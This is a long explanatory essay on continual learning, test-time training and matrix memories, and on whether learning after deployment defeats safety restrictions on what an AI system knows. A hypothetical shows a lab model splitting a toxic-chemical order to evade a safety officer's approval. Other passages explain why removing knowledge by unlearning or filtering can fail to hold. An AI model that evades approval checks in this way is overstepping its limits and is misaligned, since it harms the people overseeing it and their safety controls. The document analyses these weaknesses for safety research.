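# Test-time training, continual learning and neural memory in domain-restricted AI

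## Training-time knowledge, runtime knowledge and domain-restricted AI

Test-time training, continual learning and neural memory let an AI system keep learning after its developer has released it. With most language models, the developer trains a network, fixes the numbers that determine its behaviour, and gives every user the same network until the next version. A system with test-time training or neural memory changes some of those numbers while it processes input. Continual learning is a broader term that also covers systems that leave the numbers unchanged and store what they learn in files outside the network.

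Domain restriction is the idea in AI safety of keeping a system ignorant of chosen subjects so that it cannot act effectively on them. A developer might leave out human psychology, or the workings of companies, public institutions and power grids. The system will still learn a little about the missing subjects in use, because people will give it documents to read. A defender of the restriction can answer that there is little of this information and that people can see and delete it. The strength of this answer depends on where the system stores what it learns.

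### Weights, training and context

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, and a large language model has billions of them. The model's input is text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its output is a probability for every token that might come next. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability.

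Write θ for all the weights together and x₁, x₂, … for the tokens of a passage. The loss on the passage is

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

which is large when the model gave low probabilities to the tokens that came. The gradient ∇L(θ) gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. A gradient step moves every weight a little the other way:

θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ),

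where η, the learning rate, is a small positive number. Pretraining repeats this step over a vast collection of documents. Fine-tuning is the same operation carried out later, on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose.

Now take an imaginary supplier, Harrow Valves, that delivers only on Tuesdays. A model can come by this rule in three ways.

Harrow's website may be among the pretraining documents. Suppose that, after the words "Harrow delivers only on", the untrained model assigns "Tuesday" a probability of 0.02, which gives a loss on that token of −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. Gradient steps on this page and others like it might raise the probability to 0.6 and reduce the loss to about 0.5. The rule can then be stored as small changes across very many weights, which also store much else. Training-time knowledge is whatever a model has in its weights at release.

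If the website was never in the training data, a buyer can still paste Harrow's terms into a conversation and ask when an order will arrive. The terms are then in the model's context, the text it processes while answering, but the weights don't change. The model gives "Tuesday" a high probability because the word appears a few lines earlier. That probability falls back to its previous level when the buyer starts a new conversation.

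The third way starts with the same pasted terms, but the system computes the loss on them and immediately takes gradient steps. The model may then still answer "Tuesday" after the buyer deletes the text. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) proposes writing useful context into a model's parameters (another word for weights) so that the information remains available after the context is gone. Runtime knowledge is anything a model acquires after release, whether by reading or by changing its weights.

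Systems that update their own weights seldom change all of them. Full updates of a large model take a lot of computation and tend to disturb other abilities, according to *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026). Many methods therefore train only an adapter, a small set of added weights, and leave the original weights unchanged. In the common low-rank form (LoRA), a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, nearly 17 million numbers, is corrected using two tables of 4,096 by 8. These hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 per cent of the original, and an operator who keeps them in a separate file can remove the correction later. Other designs build in a neural memory module, a small network that stores associations from earlier input. Its weights are called fast weights because they change as the model processes input, while the slow weights stay fixed after training.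 Test-time training is the general term for updating some of a model's weights by gradient descent on the input it is handling.

Runtime weight changes may not require gradients. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a model with 27 billion parameters received its own weights and its graded answers, diagnosed its errors, and edited the weights directly. Its accuracy on problems it had not seen rose by 6.6 percentage points. This evidence is preliminary and comes from one preprint, but it is a reason to define runtime weight changes by their result rather than by the algorithm that produces them.

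### The case for keeping a system ignorant

The best-known early statement of the case is *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Kumar and Garrabrant, researchers at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They asked safety researchers to put more work into advanced systems that do without human models, by which they meant whatever a system learns in order to represent human preferences, thinking or behaviour. One example is a network that predicts whether people would approve of an outcome.

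Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is that a system's work is harder to check when the system has learned what people approve of. Suppose an AI designs a mass transit system for a new city, and its operators test it on invented city data and find that the designs look good. If the AI knows a lot about transport and little about people, a design that looks good probably is good. If it has also learned what people approve of, it may have found a design that appeals to its judges but serves the city badly, and the judges cannot easily tell because they are using their own approval to measure quality. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject, and whose mark goes up but becomes a worse measure of what the student knows. They grant that leaving out models of humans reduces the problem without ending it, because engineers who debug a system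 until its output looks right are also selecting for output that fools them.

They also argue that developers may mistakenly build something slightly different from what they intended, and that a faulty system with a good grasp of psychology can exploit oversights, hide what it is doing or persuade people. They write that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space." They give less weight to two other worries, that detailed simulations of people might themselves deserve moral concern and that predicting agents might produce agent-like parts inside the system. They think human modelling makes the second only slightly more likely.

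The drawbacks they admit are large. It is hard to say how anybody would get from a machine that proves theorems or builds things atom by atom to a better future. Written specifications of a task usually leave out something people care about, and models of people are one way to fill the gap. Imitating human thought may also be the best way to do some jobs. Tasks themselves also contain information about people. A transit system is for people, so its specification already describes them, and even abstract puzzles carry traces of whoever set them. This last problem seems to me the most awkward for a system that learns in use, because the forbidden knowledge arrives along with the work, as when a buyer asks about an order from Harrow and thereby reveals that suppliers exist.

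STEM AI, a 2020 proposal, turned the idea into a training method. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, then use transparency tools, which inspect a network's internal workings, to check that it was not representing anything beyond those problems. The hope is that the system would be powerful in technical fields but much less able to deceive people, because it would have no developed picture of how they behave. The proposal gives protein folding and nanotechnology as examples of work valuable enough to justify such a narrow system.

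Its author acknowledged several weaknesses. The most capable systems of this kind would probably still have goals that set them against humans, so safety would depend on keeping them ignorant of humans and on inspecting them. Ignorance might not be enough, because a model that considers only technical matters could create another model that considers everything else. The restriction also rules out much of the commercial use of advanced AI, as well as help with alignment research, which requires thinking about people and AI systems. The world might then get powerful new technology, including the means to build more dangerous AI, without any better understanding of how to make AI safe. Critics of the wider idea have added that human oversight of a system's reasoning itself gives the system knowledge about humans, so a strict restriction would mean giving up that oversight.

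Both proposals concern knowledge of people, but the reasoning extends to institutions and infrastructure. To have a shipment sent somewhere, a system has to know who sells the goods, which papers the seller requires and when the lorry leaves. Without this knowledge, it makes mistakes that attract attention. Harrow's delivery day is harmless by itself, but a broad restriction is based on the hypothesis that many thousands of such facts together turn technical skill into the ability to act in the world. The obvious way to impose such a restriction is pretraining data filtering, which removes documents on a chosen subject before training. However, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that learning after release could make this filtering much less useful.

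### Where runtime knowledge sits

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, contains a compact notation for what can change after release. An agent here is a language model that takes actions through software tools, and its harness is the surrounding program that keeps its files, fills its context and carries out its actions. With θₙ for the weights, sₙ for whatever the system retains outside them, and eₙ for new experience, an update is

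(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ).

In a system with frozen weights, θ stays the same and all the learning goes into s.

Context is the most temporary place to store Harrow's rule. It is quick to access and easy for a person to read, but it has a hard limit on length, and Hou and colleagues add that models attend unevenly to the contents of a long context.

A text file lasts longer. The agent might write "Harrow: Tuesdays only" in its notes, or the harness might fetch Harrow's terms from a document store whenever an order comes up. The model can use the line only after the harness has copied it into context, so a supervisor can check both the stored text and the context. To remove the rule, someone can search for "Harrow" and delete the matching entries, provided the agent has not copied the rule elsewhere.

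Changed weights contain no text to search. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* remarks that even a specialist would struggle to work out a model's purpose from a list of weights such as −0.180 and 0.191. It also reports researchers' claim that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could recognise, from the weights alone, a network trained to play the video game Pong. This finding suggests that the opacity of weights is a matter of degree, but the models in these experiments were thousands of times smaller than Astra, so for now it is little help in finding a delivery rule in a large model.

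According to Hou and colleagues, writing takes fewer resources and the contents become easier to interpret as one moves from weights to external memory to context, but recall becomes less stable. A developer who wants an agent to remember reliably therefore has a reason to store information in the weights, even though they are the hardest to inspect.

Some storage fits none of these descriptions neatly. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes memory held as discrete units that one can open and edit, memory held in parameters, and "latent" memory, held in a model's hidden states or other continuous representations. A system with latent memory could store lists of numbers computed from Harrow's terms instead of the words. Its weights would not change, but the entry would be as unreadable as a weight. If the numbers are stored separately, an operator can still delete them like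 a file.

### How long an update lasts and who shares it

A weight update can be temporary, disappearing after one document, task or session, or lasting, carrying over into later ones. The same gradient step on the same page can be either, depending on whether the operator restores the old weights afterwards. If a model compresses Harrow's terms into fast weights and the system resets these weights at the end of the document, the model loses the rule, much as it would if its context were cleared.

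A system can also turn temporary knowledge into longer-lasting knowledge. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes a Google Research method with two phases. In the "wake" phase, short-term components hold new information. In a scheduled "sleep" phase, the system moves that information into slower-changing weights and resets the short-term components. Anyone who inspected only the reset components would wrongly conclude that the information was gone, so a promise that updates are temporary has to cover the whole system.

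Updates also differ in whom they affect. If an operator trains a separate adapter for each customer, the rule about Tuesdays is stored only in the buyer's assistant. If the operator instead trains what it learns from all customers into the weights behind every copy, the rule also reaches people who have never dealt with Harrow. Text can be shared too. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* mentions several coding agents working from one instruction file. The paper is most concerned about opaque memories common to many copies, and about unbounded updates, which let a system drift arbitrarily far from the version its developer tested. It treats all of these as differences of degree. A private update that the system discards after one document is close to ordinary reading, while lasting, shared and unbounded updates are close to a further round of training, on material that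 perhaps nobody selected with the restriction in mind.

### What counts as continual learning

In classical continual learning, one network trains on a series of tasks, with little or no access to the data from earlier ones, and the aim is to keep the total loss over all tasks low. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data erases earlier knowledge or behaviour. Gradient steps that teach a model about Harrow change weights that also serve other purposes, and may make the model worse at arithmetic or less polite. Researchers described the effect in 1989, and much of the field's work since has addressed the trade-off between learning new things readily and retaining earlier learning.

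Hou and colleagues observe that this tradition assumed learning happens before deployment, in the weights, and by gradient descent. Recent authors have dropped all three assumptions. *Continual Learning Exam* counts any retained change that improves later work, whether in the weights or in the harness, and counts test-time training only when the system keeps the useful changes. The 17 configurations it tested ran on models with frozen weights that kept notes and skills between assignments, and the best passed 47.67 per cent of the 600 levels. Some writers on AI safety go further and count learning within a very long context as a weak form of continual learning, provided the context lasts long enough to be useful.

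These definitions all involve learning from a stream of new data after release while keeping earlier abilities. They don't specify where the learning is stored. An assistant that writes Harrow's delivery day in a notes file and one that trains it into the weights of every copy can both be continual learners, but only the first lets an operator open the file, read the rule and delete it.

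## The argument that learning in deployment defeats a knowledge restriction

Being able to open a file and delete a rule is one of several advantages that the case for domain restriction depends on. As a list of premises, the case is:

1. To do serious harm in the world, a system needs knowledge of certain subjects, such as how institutions and infrastructure work.
2. A system trained without text on these subjects lacks that knowledge when its developer releases it.
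3. What the system learns about them at runtime is too little to fill the gap.
4. What it learns is also too shallow, because it cannot combine the new facts with the rest of its knowledge.
5. Overseers can see what it has learned.
6. Overseers can remove what it has learned.

If all six hold, the system cannot do this kind of harm, or people can return it to a state in which it cannot.

Different writers have defended parts of this list. Fabien Roger's *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (2024) defends a narrow version of the premise about harm. If people worry that a model will help build bioweapons because it has memorised the relevant facts, removing those facts removes the worry. *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset* notes that an AI that knows nothing is very safe but useless, and suggests that developers could probably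 drop a few subjects, such as the methods people use to detect misaligned systems, with almost no loss of general ability. Anthropic used a classifier to find harmful information in pretraining data, removed it, and trained new models from scratch. It reported that this could reduce harmful knowledge without otherwise making the models worse.

These restrictions remove only narrow areas of knowledge. Institutions appear in almost every kind of writing, including novels and chemical safety sheets, so a developer would find it much harder to make a model ignorant of them.

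The last four premises depend on four differences between context and weights: quantity, integration, visibility and removability. The Harrow example illustrated visibility and removability. The difference in quantity is that pretraining covers far more text than a context can hold. The difference in integration is that training connects a fact with others, so a model can use it in situations its source doesn't cover.

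The argument does not depend on all four differences. People need to find and delete runtime knowledge only if there is enough of it, in enough depth, to be useful. The restriction then depends on both visibility and removability, because people can remove only what they have noticed, and they have to notice it before the system acts.

### A materials-design model at work

In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a model to design battery materials, using text on physics, chemistry and mathematics but leaving out text on companies, law, government and trade. A laboratory uses the model to propose compounds and plan how to make them. The plans only work if the ingredients are available, so the staff let the model read purchase orders, permits and emails.

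These documents show that orders above €5,000 go to a safety officer, while smaller ones need only a team leader's signature. They also show that the laboratory's permit covers 2 kilograms of a toxic chemical, and that nobody compares the orders with the permit until an inspection in November. If instructed to get results quickly, the model could split a large order for the chemical into three small ones, leaving the laboratory with 6 kilograms that no safety officer has approved.

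The premise that this harm requires knowledge looks right. A model with no knowledge of approval limits would submit a single order, and the safety officer would stop it. The premise that the model lacks the knowledge at release also holds for the laboratory's own rules, which no training corpus contained. It is less certain that the model lacks the general idea that people need permission to buy things, since chemistry papers mention suppliers and regulations.

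The first case is a model with frozen weights. If the laboratory produces 30,000 tokens of orders, permits and emails each working day, a context of a million tokens would hold 33 working days of this text, and a year would come to 7.5 million tokens. The limit is more or less restrictive depending on how the work is recorded. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that a million tokens cover at most half an hour of computer work recorded as screenshots, and that eight months would take 10 billion. If text and audio are enough, about 40 million tokens might hold several months of work experience.

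However, splitting the order takes only three facts, which fit into about a hundred tokens. A limit on quantity can prevent a broad education in how institutions work, but it does very little to keep out a few local facts that happen to be needed.

To use these facts, the model would have to integrate them. An argument by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, supports the restriction here, although he made it for another purpose. In the discussion under his post *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he imagines training a language model on data with no linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, and then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context. He predicts that it could not answer hard questions that go beyond the textbooks. The model computes each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can build only on earlier ones. Understanding eigenvectors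 requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. Byrnes thinks one pass has too few steps to build up this understanding. He also thinks writing notes would not help, because the model would have to make sense of them from scratch in the next pass.

A commenter replied that when a model writes out an explanation, it returns the results of its late layers to the input, where the early layers can use them in the next pass. Reinforcement learning could teach a model to write the explanations that help it most. The commenter agreed that current models are bad at this. Byrnes answered that the textbooks already contain good explanations, and noted that nobody had done the experiment.

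The materials model probably has an easier task than the one Byrnes imagines. Understanding an approval limit takes two or three ideas, and a model that can plan a reaction below a maximum temperature already has the general concept of staying under a threshold. His argument would be more reassuring if the harm required a working understanding of contract law or electricity markets.

If the weights are frozen, the laboratory can list every document the model has read, but somebody would still have to notice the problem. That is hard, because a year of documents is about as long as sixty novels and none of the three relevant passages looks dangerous. Removing the passages is easy by comparison, as with Harrow's terms.

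### The same model with lasting updates

Suppose the laboratory fine-tunes the model every night on the day's documents and keeps the updated weights. Samuel Knoche's *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (2026) describes a similar hypothetical commercial service, in which companies would pay for a model whose weights are continually updated on their code, internal documents and staff messages. The model would know more about the company than any single employee.

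Context length no longer limits how much the model can accumulate, but *Prosaic Continual Learning*, by a writer using the name HunterJay, describes a practical limit. Even a month's record of work is a tiny amount of data for fine-tuning. HunterJay thinks it cannot reliably teach a model new things, although it might bring out knowledge the model already has. This would favour the restriction, since a model trained without text on institutions should have little knowledge of them to bring out.

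The updates might also deepen the model's understanding. Knoche suspects that learning in context mostly recombines representations a model already has, while weight changes could form new abstractions. If so, a year of updates could give the materials model a general grasp of how budgets, approvals and inspections fit together, which it could apply to organisations it has never read about.

The staff can still see what goes into the nightly training, but they can no longer see directly what the model has kept. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives a similar example, an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Before release, evaluators find that it has only a limited ability to exploit security flaws. It then learns from security researchers who discuss such flaws for legitimate reasons, and after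 six months the evaluation no longer describes it accurately, even though nobody has attacked it or meant to teach it anything dangerous.

According to the same Oxford piece, an operator can delete a harmful document that a system retrieves, but removing harmful patterns from the weights requires changing the weights selectively, which nobody knows how to do reliably. This slightly overstates the problem, because a laboratory that saves the weights every night can go back to an earlier version. But it would lose all the useful chemistry the model had learned since then, and it would have to know when the model learned the rule. There may be no single date if forty documents mention the approval limit over the year.

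Selective removal can also look successful when it isn't. *Bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* describes an experiment with two student networks that gave the same outputs as a model that had never learned a chosen subject. One student started from weights that already encoded the subject, and the other started from random weights. When the researchers fine-tuned both on the subject, the first recovered the ability quickly, while the second learned it about as slowly as the model without that knowledge. The post concludes that it may not be possible to robustly remove knowledge once a model has learned it, at least not efficiently.

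One reason Anthropic gives for filtering data before training is that knowledge is hard to remove from a model afterwards. Lasting updates to the weights after release raise the same concern, because whatever the model learns from them may be just as hard to remove.

### The last-mover argument

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a LessWrong post from June 2026, generalises this worry. Developers of frozen models have what the post calls a last-mover advantage. They filter the data, train the model, test it and release it, and no later training undoes their work. Continual learning ends this advantage because the last round of training happens during deployment, on whatever text users supply.

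The post grants that a frozen model can already read information that its developers withheld. But it claims that the model can process and combine only a limited amount of this information in context, whereas a continual learner could learn from all of it. An operator could add a second filter to screen material before the model learns from it. Harmful material would be harder to catch there than on current fine-tuning services, which check a customer's whole dataset at once. A malicious user could give a continual learner the material one item at a time, and each item might look innocent.

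In the laboratory, this could happen without malice. One document is an order for €4,900, another is an email asking a colleague to "keep it under five", and a third is the permit. A filter that judges each document separately has no good reason to block any of them. Even if a filter recognises the approval limit and catches 99 per cent of the documents that reveal it, the chance that it catches all of forty such documents in a year is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67 per cent, if its errors are independent. One missed document may have little effect on the weights. In a text memory, it could be enough for the system to learn the rule, but somebody could later find the document and delete it.

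The post allows that pretraining filters may still be useful for shaping a model's tendencies early in training. It also acknowledges that filtering is the strongest current defence against people who deliberately retrain a model on the missing subject, but argues that this defence is unlikely to carry over to continual learners. It gives little support for that claim. One reason to doubt it is that a model that resists a certain amount of hostile training should also resist a similar amount of incidental training at work. How much training it takes to overcome the filter is a question for the experiments on filtered models.

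Learning in deployment is less likely to defeat a knowledge restriction if the system stores what it learns as text, because a filter can then check what the system has retained as well as what it was shown. According to the post, letting operators switch off updates on chosen inputs would also help. These are arguments about how such systems would behave, and the post contains no measurements of its own.

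### Retrieval without a weight change

A sceptic might say that weight updates make little difference because retrieval already defeats the restriction. A model with a search tool can bring almost any missing subject into its context. Even after developers erase a subject from a model, the model can often use it again when someone supplies the material in a prompt. In the laboratory, a frozen model with the right three documents could already have split the order.

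This is a good objection to the claim that weight updates in particular defeat the restriction. But it doesn't support the restriction, because it implies that some harmful uses of runtime knowledge are possible even with frozen weights. It also leaves two of the four differences in place. The laboratory decides which document stores the model can search, can log what it retrieves, and can withdraw access. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative separates retrieval and chat memory from continual learning for this reason. Retrieval helps a system obtain the missing knowledge, but that knowledge is harder for people to find and remove after a lasting update.

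### Whether text memory is enough

Another reply is that companies may never need to deploy weight updates. HunterJay argues that long contexts, good summaries and detailed documentation can replace them for most practical work. After each task, the model writes a few short memories, which stay in its context, and longer documentation, which it can look up on disk.

HunterJay illustrates the space this needs with invented figures. Take a context of a million tokens and reserve half of it for the current task. If the model does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories after each one, the other half lasts

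500,000 / (10 × 1,000) = 50 days.

At 1,000 tokens a day in total, the space for memories would last 500 days. By then the developer may have released a better model, which would inherit and compress the memories. HunterJay was fairly confident of the main claim but had not tested the proposed way of training models to write better memories.

This arrangement has commercial advantages. A company with its own version of the weights may have to retrain whenever a new model comes out. Separate weights for each customer also make it harder to process many customers' requests together, and processing them together is a large part of why these models are cheap to run. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* therefore concludes that AI companies are somewhat unlikely to release systems with opaque, unbounded updates to the public. It still predicts open-source releases of such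 systems once continual learning is widespread, and if they turn out to be much more capable, companies may feel pressure to follow.

Memory stored as text would still be removable, but it is less certain that people could understand what it contains. HunterJay's proposed training would penalise long memories, and HunterJay acknowledges that this could push a model towards dense notes that are hard to read.

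Byrnes makes the opposing claim in a comment under *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*. He is discussing open-ended continual learning, meaning something like what humans have done since 30000 BC, inventing new fields and then further fields that build on them, with no outside help. He believes language models cannot do this. If they can, he thinks they would need continual weight updates, because otherwise the context would have to hold centuries of knowledge that was absent from pretraining. Another participant, who was also writing about continual learning, agreed that weight updates are probably necessary.

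These positions are more compatible than they look, because HunterJay is mostly writing about an assistant that has to learn how one company works, and Byrnes about a system that invents new sciences. Notes could be enough for such an assistant even if Byrnes is entirely right.

Proponents of domain restriction often have systems for difficult science in mind, as in the STEM AI proposal. The 2026 LessWrong post suggests that unbounded weight updates might still be necessary for mathematics and cancer research. So the systems with the strongest case for a restriction may also be those whose operators most want to update the weights.

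The other complication is that notes may be of little use to a model that lacks the background to understand them. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes imagines giving an adult from 30000 BC a database of modern textbooks and asking for a cheaper laser sensor. The database is no help to someone who does not know what a laser is. Byrnes adds that ordinary language models rarely have this problem, because pretraining has given them a decent understanding of nearly everything people have written down. A knowledge restriction creates this problem deliberately. A note saying "approval limit €5,000" is useful to a model that has learned how approvals work, but may be nearly useless to one that has not. Success with text memory in ordinary assistants is therefore weak evidence about restricted ones. If notes do work badly for restricted models, the restriction is working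 as intended, but the operator also has a new reason to try weight updates.

As a compromise, the laboratory could update the model's weights on scientific results, such as measured conductivities, and keep office documents, such as purchase orders, as text in a searchable store. The separation would be imperfect, because laboratory notebooks record late deliveries and refused permits as well as conductivities.

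### Whether bounds on updates would help

Operators could also allow weight updates but limit how far the model can drift from the version its developer tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists such drift bounds among possible responses, with automatic re-evaluation when a model exceeds them, but says none of its proposals is fully developed.

A bound has to apply to the total change. If each nightly update may move the weights by 0.1 per cent of their overall size, 250 updates in the same direction could move them by 25 per cent. Even a bound on the total restricts only how much the weights change, whatever the subject, and it can't be used to find out what the model has learned. It could plausibly stop the materials model from acquiring a broad understanding of institutions, which would support the premises about quantity and integration. But learning the approval limit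 might need only a very small change, and a bound loose enough to let the model learn useful chemistry may also allow that change.

### Which premises are empirical

Most of the dispute is about facts that experiments could settle. To test whether harm requires the missing knowledge, researchers could give harmful tasks to models with similar technical skills but different knowledge of institutions. The answer will depend on which harms they include, because splitting an order takes much less knowledge than disabling a power grid, and the choice of harms is partly a matter of judgement.

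Whether a model is ignorant at release also has to be tested, and poor answers are not enough to establish it. Roger describes a stricter test that he developed with Aghyad Deeb for models whose developers have tried to remove information. The tester fine-tunes the model on some of a set of independent facts that should all be gone, then checks whether it gets better at the others. Since the facts are independent, learning some should not teach the rest, so an improvement suggests that the information was still in the weights.

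Testing the premises about quantity and integration would require something like Byrnes's missing-textbook experiment, with institutions as the missing subject. One copy of a restricted model would receive the documents in context and another would train on them. Both would then try to solve problems that the documents do not answer directly.

How easily overseers can see and remove a system's memories depends partly on design, since engineers decide whether the system stores them as text. Experiments can test whether overseers would notice three harmless-looking documents among thousands, and whether a model relearns a deleted subject unusually fast. The assumption that companies will deploy lasting weight updates at all is a forecast, and whether it proves right depends on cost and competition as well as on what the methods can do.

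## The mathematics of storing what a model reads in its weights

A system that learns through its weights needs a rule for turning text into weight changes. The simplest rules update a single table of numbers. Researchers call this table both a set of weights and a compressed form of the context, and for some models both descriptions are exactly right.

### Memory as a matrix

Most large language models are transformers, which rely on an operation called attention. For each token, an attention layer uses the slow weights to compute three vectors (lists of numbers), called the key, the value and the query. The layer keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens. To process a new token, it compares the token's query with every stored key and returns a weighted average of the values, with most of the weight on values whose keys resemble the query. The store of keys and values grows with every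 token the model reads.

A matrix memory is a fixed-size table of numbers W. Multiplying W by a key k should give approximately the value v paired with that key. In the Harrow example, k might represent "Harrow's delivery day" and v "Tuesday", although vectors in a real model seldom correspond to phrases so neatly.

Linear attention, a cheaper variant of attention, fills such a matrix by the additive rule

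W_new = W + v kᵀ.

The outer product v kᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of v times the j-th number of k. If W was all zeros before the update and k has length 1, then W_new k = v(kᵀk) = v, so multiplying W_new by the key returns its value exactly. To read from the memory, the layer multiplies W by the current query q.

Ordinary attention passes its similarity scores through the softmax, a function that exaggerates the largest scores and makes all the scores add up to one. Irie and Gershman (2025) show in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* that without the softmax, a layer that keeps every key and value in context gives the same outputs as a layer that updates a weight matrix at every token. If the stored keys are the columns of a matrix K and the values are the columns of V, the output for a query q is V(Kᵀq). This equals (VKᵀ)q, and VKᵀ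 is the sum of all the outer products, which is the weight matrix W.

### The delta rule and where it came from

The additive rule takes no account of what the memory already contains. If Harrow moves its deliveries to Thursday, the rule adds "Thursday" on top of "Tuesday" under the same key, and the memory returns the sum of the two. The delta rule first recalls the old value and then writes only the correction. It is one gradient step on half the squared error between the recalled value and the true one:

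ℓ(W) = ½‖Wk − v‖².

The gradient of this loss is (Wk − v)kᵀ, so a step of size η gives

W_new = W + η(v − Wk)kᵀ.

For a key of length 1, the memory returns (1 − η)Wk + ηv after the update. With η = 1 this is the new value, and with η = 0.5 it is the average of the old and new values. The additive rule is also a gradient step, but on the loss −vᵀWk, which has no minimum because it keeps falling as the recalled value grows in the direction of v.

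Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published the delta rule in 1960, decades before it was used inside a language model. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) reports that researchers in the 1980s had combined slow weights with fast ones, but that no network had learned by gradient descent to compute the changes to the fast weights. Between 1991 and 1993, Schmidhuber proposed networks that do this, called fast weight programmers. A slow network reads the input and produces two vectors, and their outer product changes the weights of a fast network. To change a 64 by 64 weight matrix, the slow network therefore needs only 128 outputs instead of 4,096.

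The 2021 paper showed that linear attention is the same system, apart from a scaling factor that some versions include. It also replaced the additive rule with the delta rule and made the slow network set η for each token. Later papers call this design DeltaNet.

### A worked example

In a memory that stores single numbers under keys of two numbers each, W is a pair of numbers. If W starts at (0, 0) and is updated by the delta rule with η = 1, storing the value 1 at key (1, 0) changes W to (1, 0), and then storing 2 at key (0, 1) changes it to (1, 2). The memory now returns the exact value stored at each key.

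Now store the value 0 at key (0.6, 0.8), which also has length 1. The memory currently returns 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2 for this key, so the error is 0 − 2.2 = −2.2. The update is

(1, 2) − 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.32, 0.24).

The new key now returns −0.32 × 0.6 + 0.24 × 0.8 = 0, as it should. But the first key returns −0.32 instead of 1, and the second returns 0.24 instead of 2.

This is called interference, and it happens because writing at k changes what another key k′ returns by the error times kᵀk′, which measures how much the two keys overlap. The overlap between (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0) is 0.6, so the first answer changes by −2.2 × 0.6 = −1.32. Perpendicular keys have zero overlap, so writing at one doesn't change what the other returns, but two dimensions have room for only two mutually perpendicular keys. No update rule could have stored all three items correctly, because the first two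 are both right only if W is (1, 2), and the third key then returns 2.2.

The table compares three ways of storing the same items. For softmax attention, the similarity scores are multiplied by 10 to make the lookup sharper.

| Query | True value | Additive rule | Delta rule | Softmax attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | −0.32 | 0.98 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 2 | 0.24 | 1.76 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 2.2 | 0 | 0.25 |

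Softmax attention gets none of the values exactly right, but it comes reasonably close on all of them because it keeps three separate entries, while the matrix has only two numbers.

Schlag and colleagues measured the capacity limit with random key-value pairs, using keys of 64 numbers. Linear attention began to make errors at about 60 pairs. Functions that expanded the keys to 128, 256 or 384 numbers raised the limit in proportion, and softmax attention had difficulty only above 500 pairs. In a second test, keys received new values partway through a sequence, and the model had to recall the latest value for each key. It could do this with the delta rule but not with the additive rule.

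The difference was also large on real text. The researchers trained models of about 90 million weights on Wikipedia articles and let the memory run on without a cut-off. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better. The delta-rule model reached 29.4, while the additive-rule model was above 260.

Limited capacity helps a knowledge restriction, since a small fixed matrix cannot store a library. Removing what the matrix has already stored is harder. The third write in the example could be an attempt to erase whatever the memory returns for the key (0.6, 0.8). It succeeds for that key, but it corrupts two other items and leaves a trace of 0.24 under a neighbouring key.

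An additive memory is easier to repair, because anyone who knows a stored pair can subtract its outer product and leave the rest intact. With the delta rule at η = 1, the old contents cannot be recovered from the new ones. A memory of (1.6, 2.8) would also have become (−0.32, 0.24) after the same write, so the final numbers are consistent with a first value of either 1 or 1.6. A write with a smaller step can in principle be reversed, but only by someone who knows the exact key, value and step size. In practice an operator would restore a saved copy, or clear the memory and process the text again without the unwanted item.

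### From a matrix to a small network

The matrix can give way to a small neural network g, whose fast weights W the system trains to produce each value from its key. This is test-time training with key-value binding. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, give the loss for one token as

ℓ(W) = ‖g(θ_K x; W) − θ_V x‖²,

where x is the layer's numerical representation of the token, and the slow matrices θ_K and θ_V turn it into a key and a value. After a gradient step on W, the layer applies the updated network to the query θ_Q x and passes on the result.

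The model learns in two loops. The inner loop changes W as the model reads. In the outer loop, which happens before release, the developer runs the inner loop on many training sequences and adjusts θ_K, θ_V, θ_Q and the starting value of W so that the model predicts well after the inner updates. Only the inner loop continues in use, so what the fast weights can store depends on keys and values shaped by the developer's training. A model trained without text on institutions might form poor keys for an approval limit and store it badly. That would help restrict the model to its domain, but it is a conjecture that the equations do not settle.

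Tandon and colleagues note that several familiar designs are special cases of this scheme, crediting earlier work on these layers by Yu Sun and others. For example, if g is a plain matrix, the gradient step is the delta rule and the layer is DeltaNet.

The system reduces to linear attention if g is a matrix that starts at zero and it computes every gradient at those initial weights rather than the updated ones. The recalled value is then always zero, so the error is v, and each step adds a multiple of v kᵀ. The write for the third item therefore did not account for the first two, which is why the additive column in the table is wrong only for that item.

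Ordinary self-attention corresponds to a learner with no fitted weights at all. Such a "non-parametric" learner keeps every example and answers a query by averaging the stored values, weighted by how similar their keys are to the query:

y = Σᵢ exp(kᵢᵀq) vᵢ / Σⱼ exp(kⱼᵀq).

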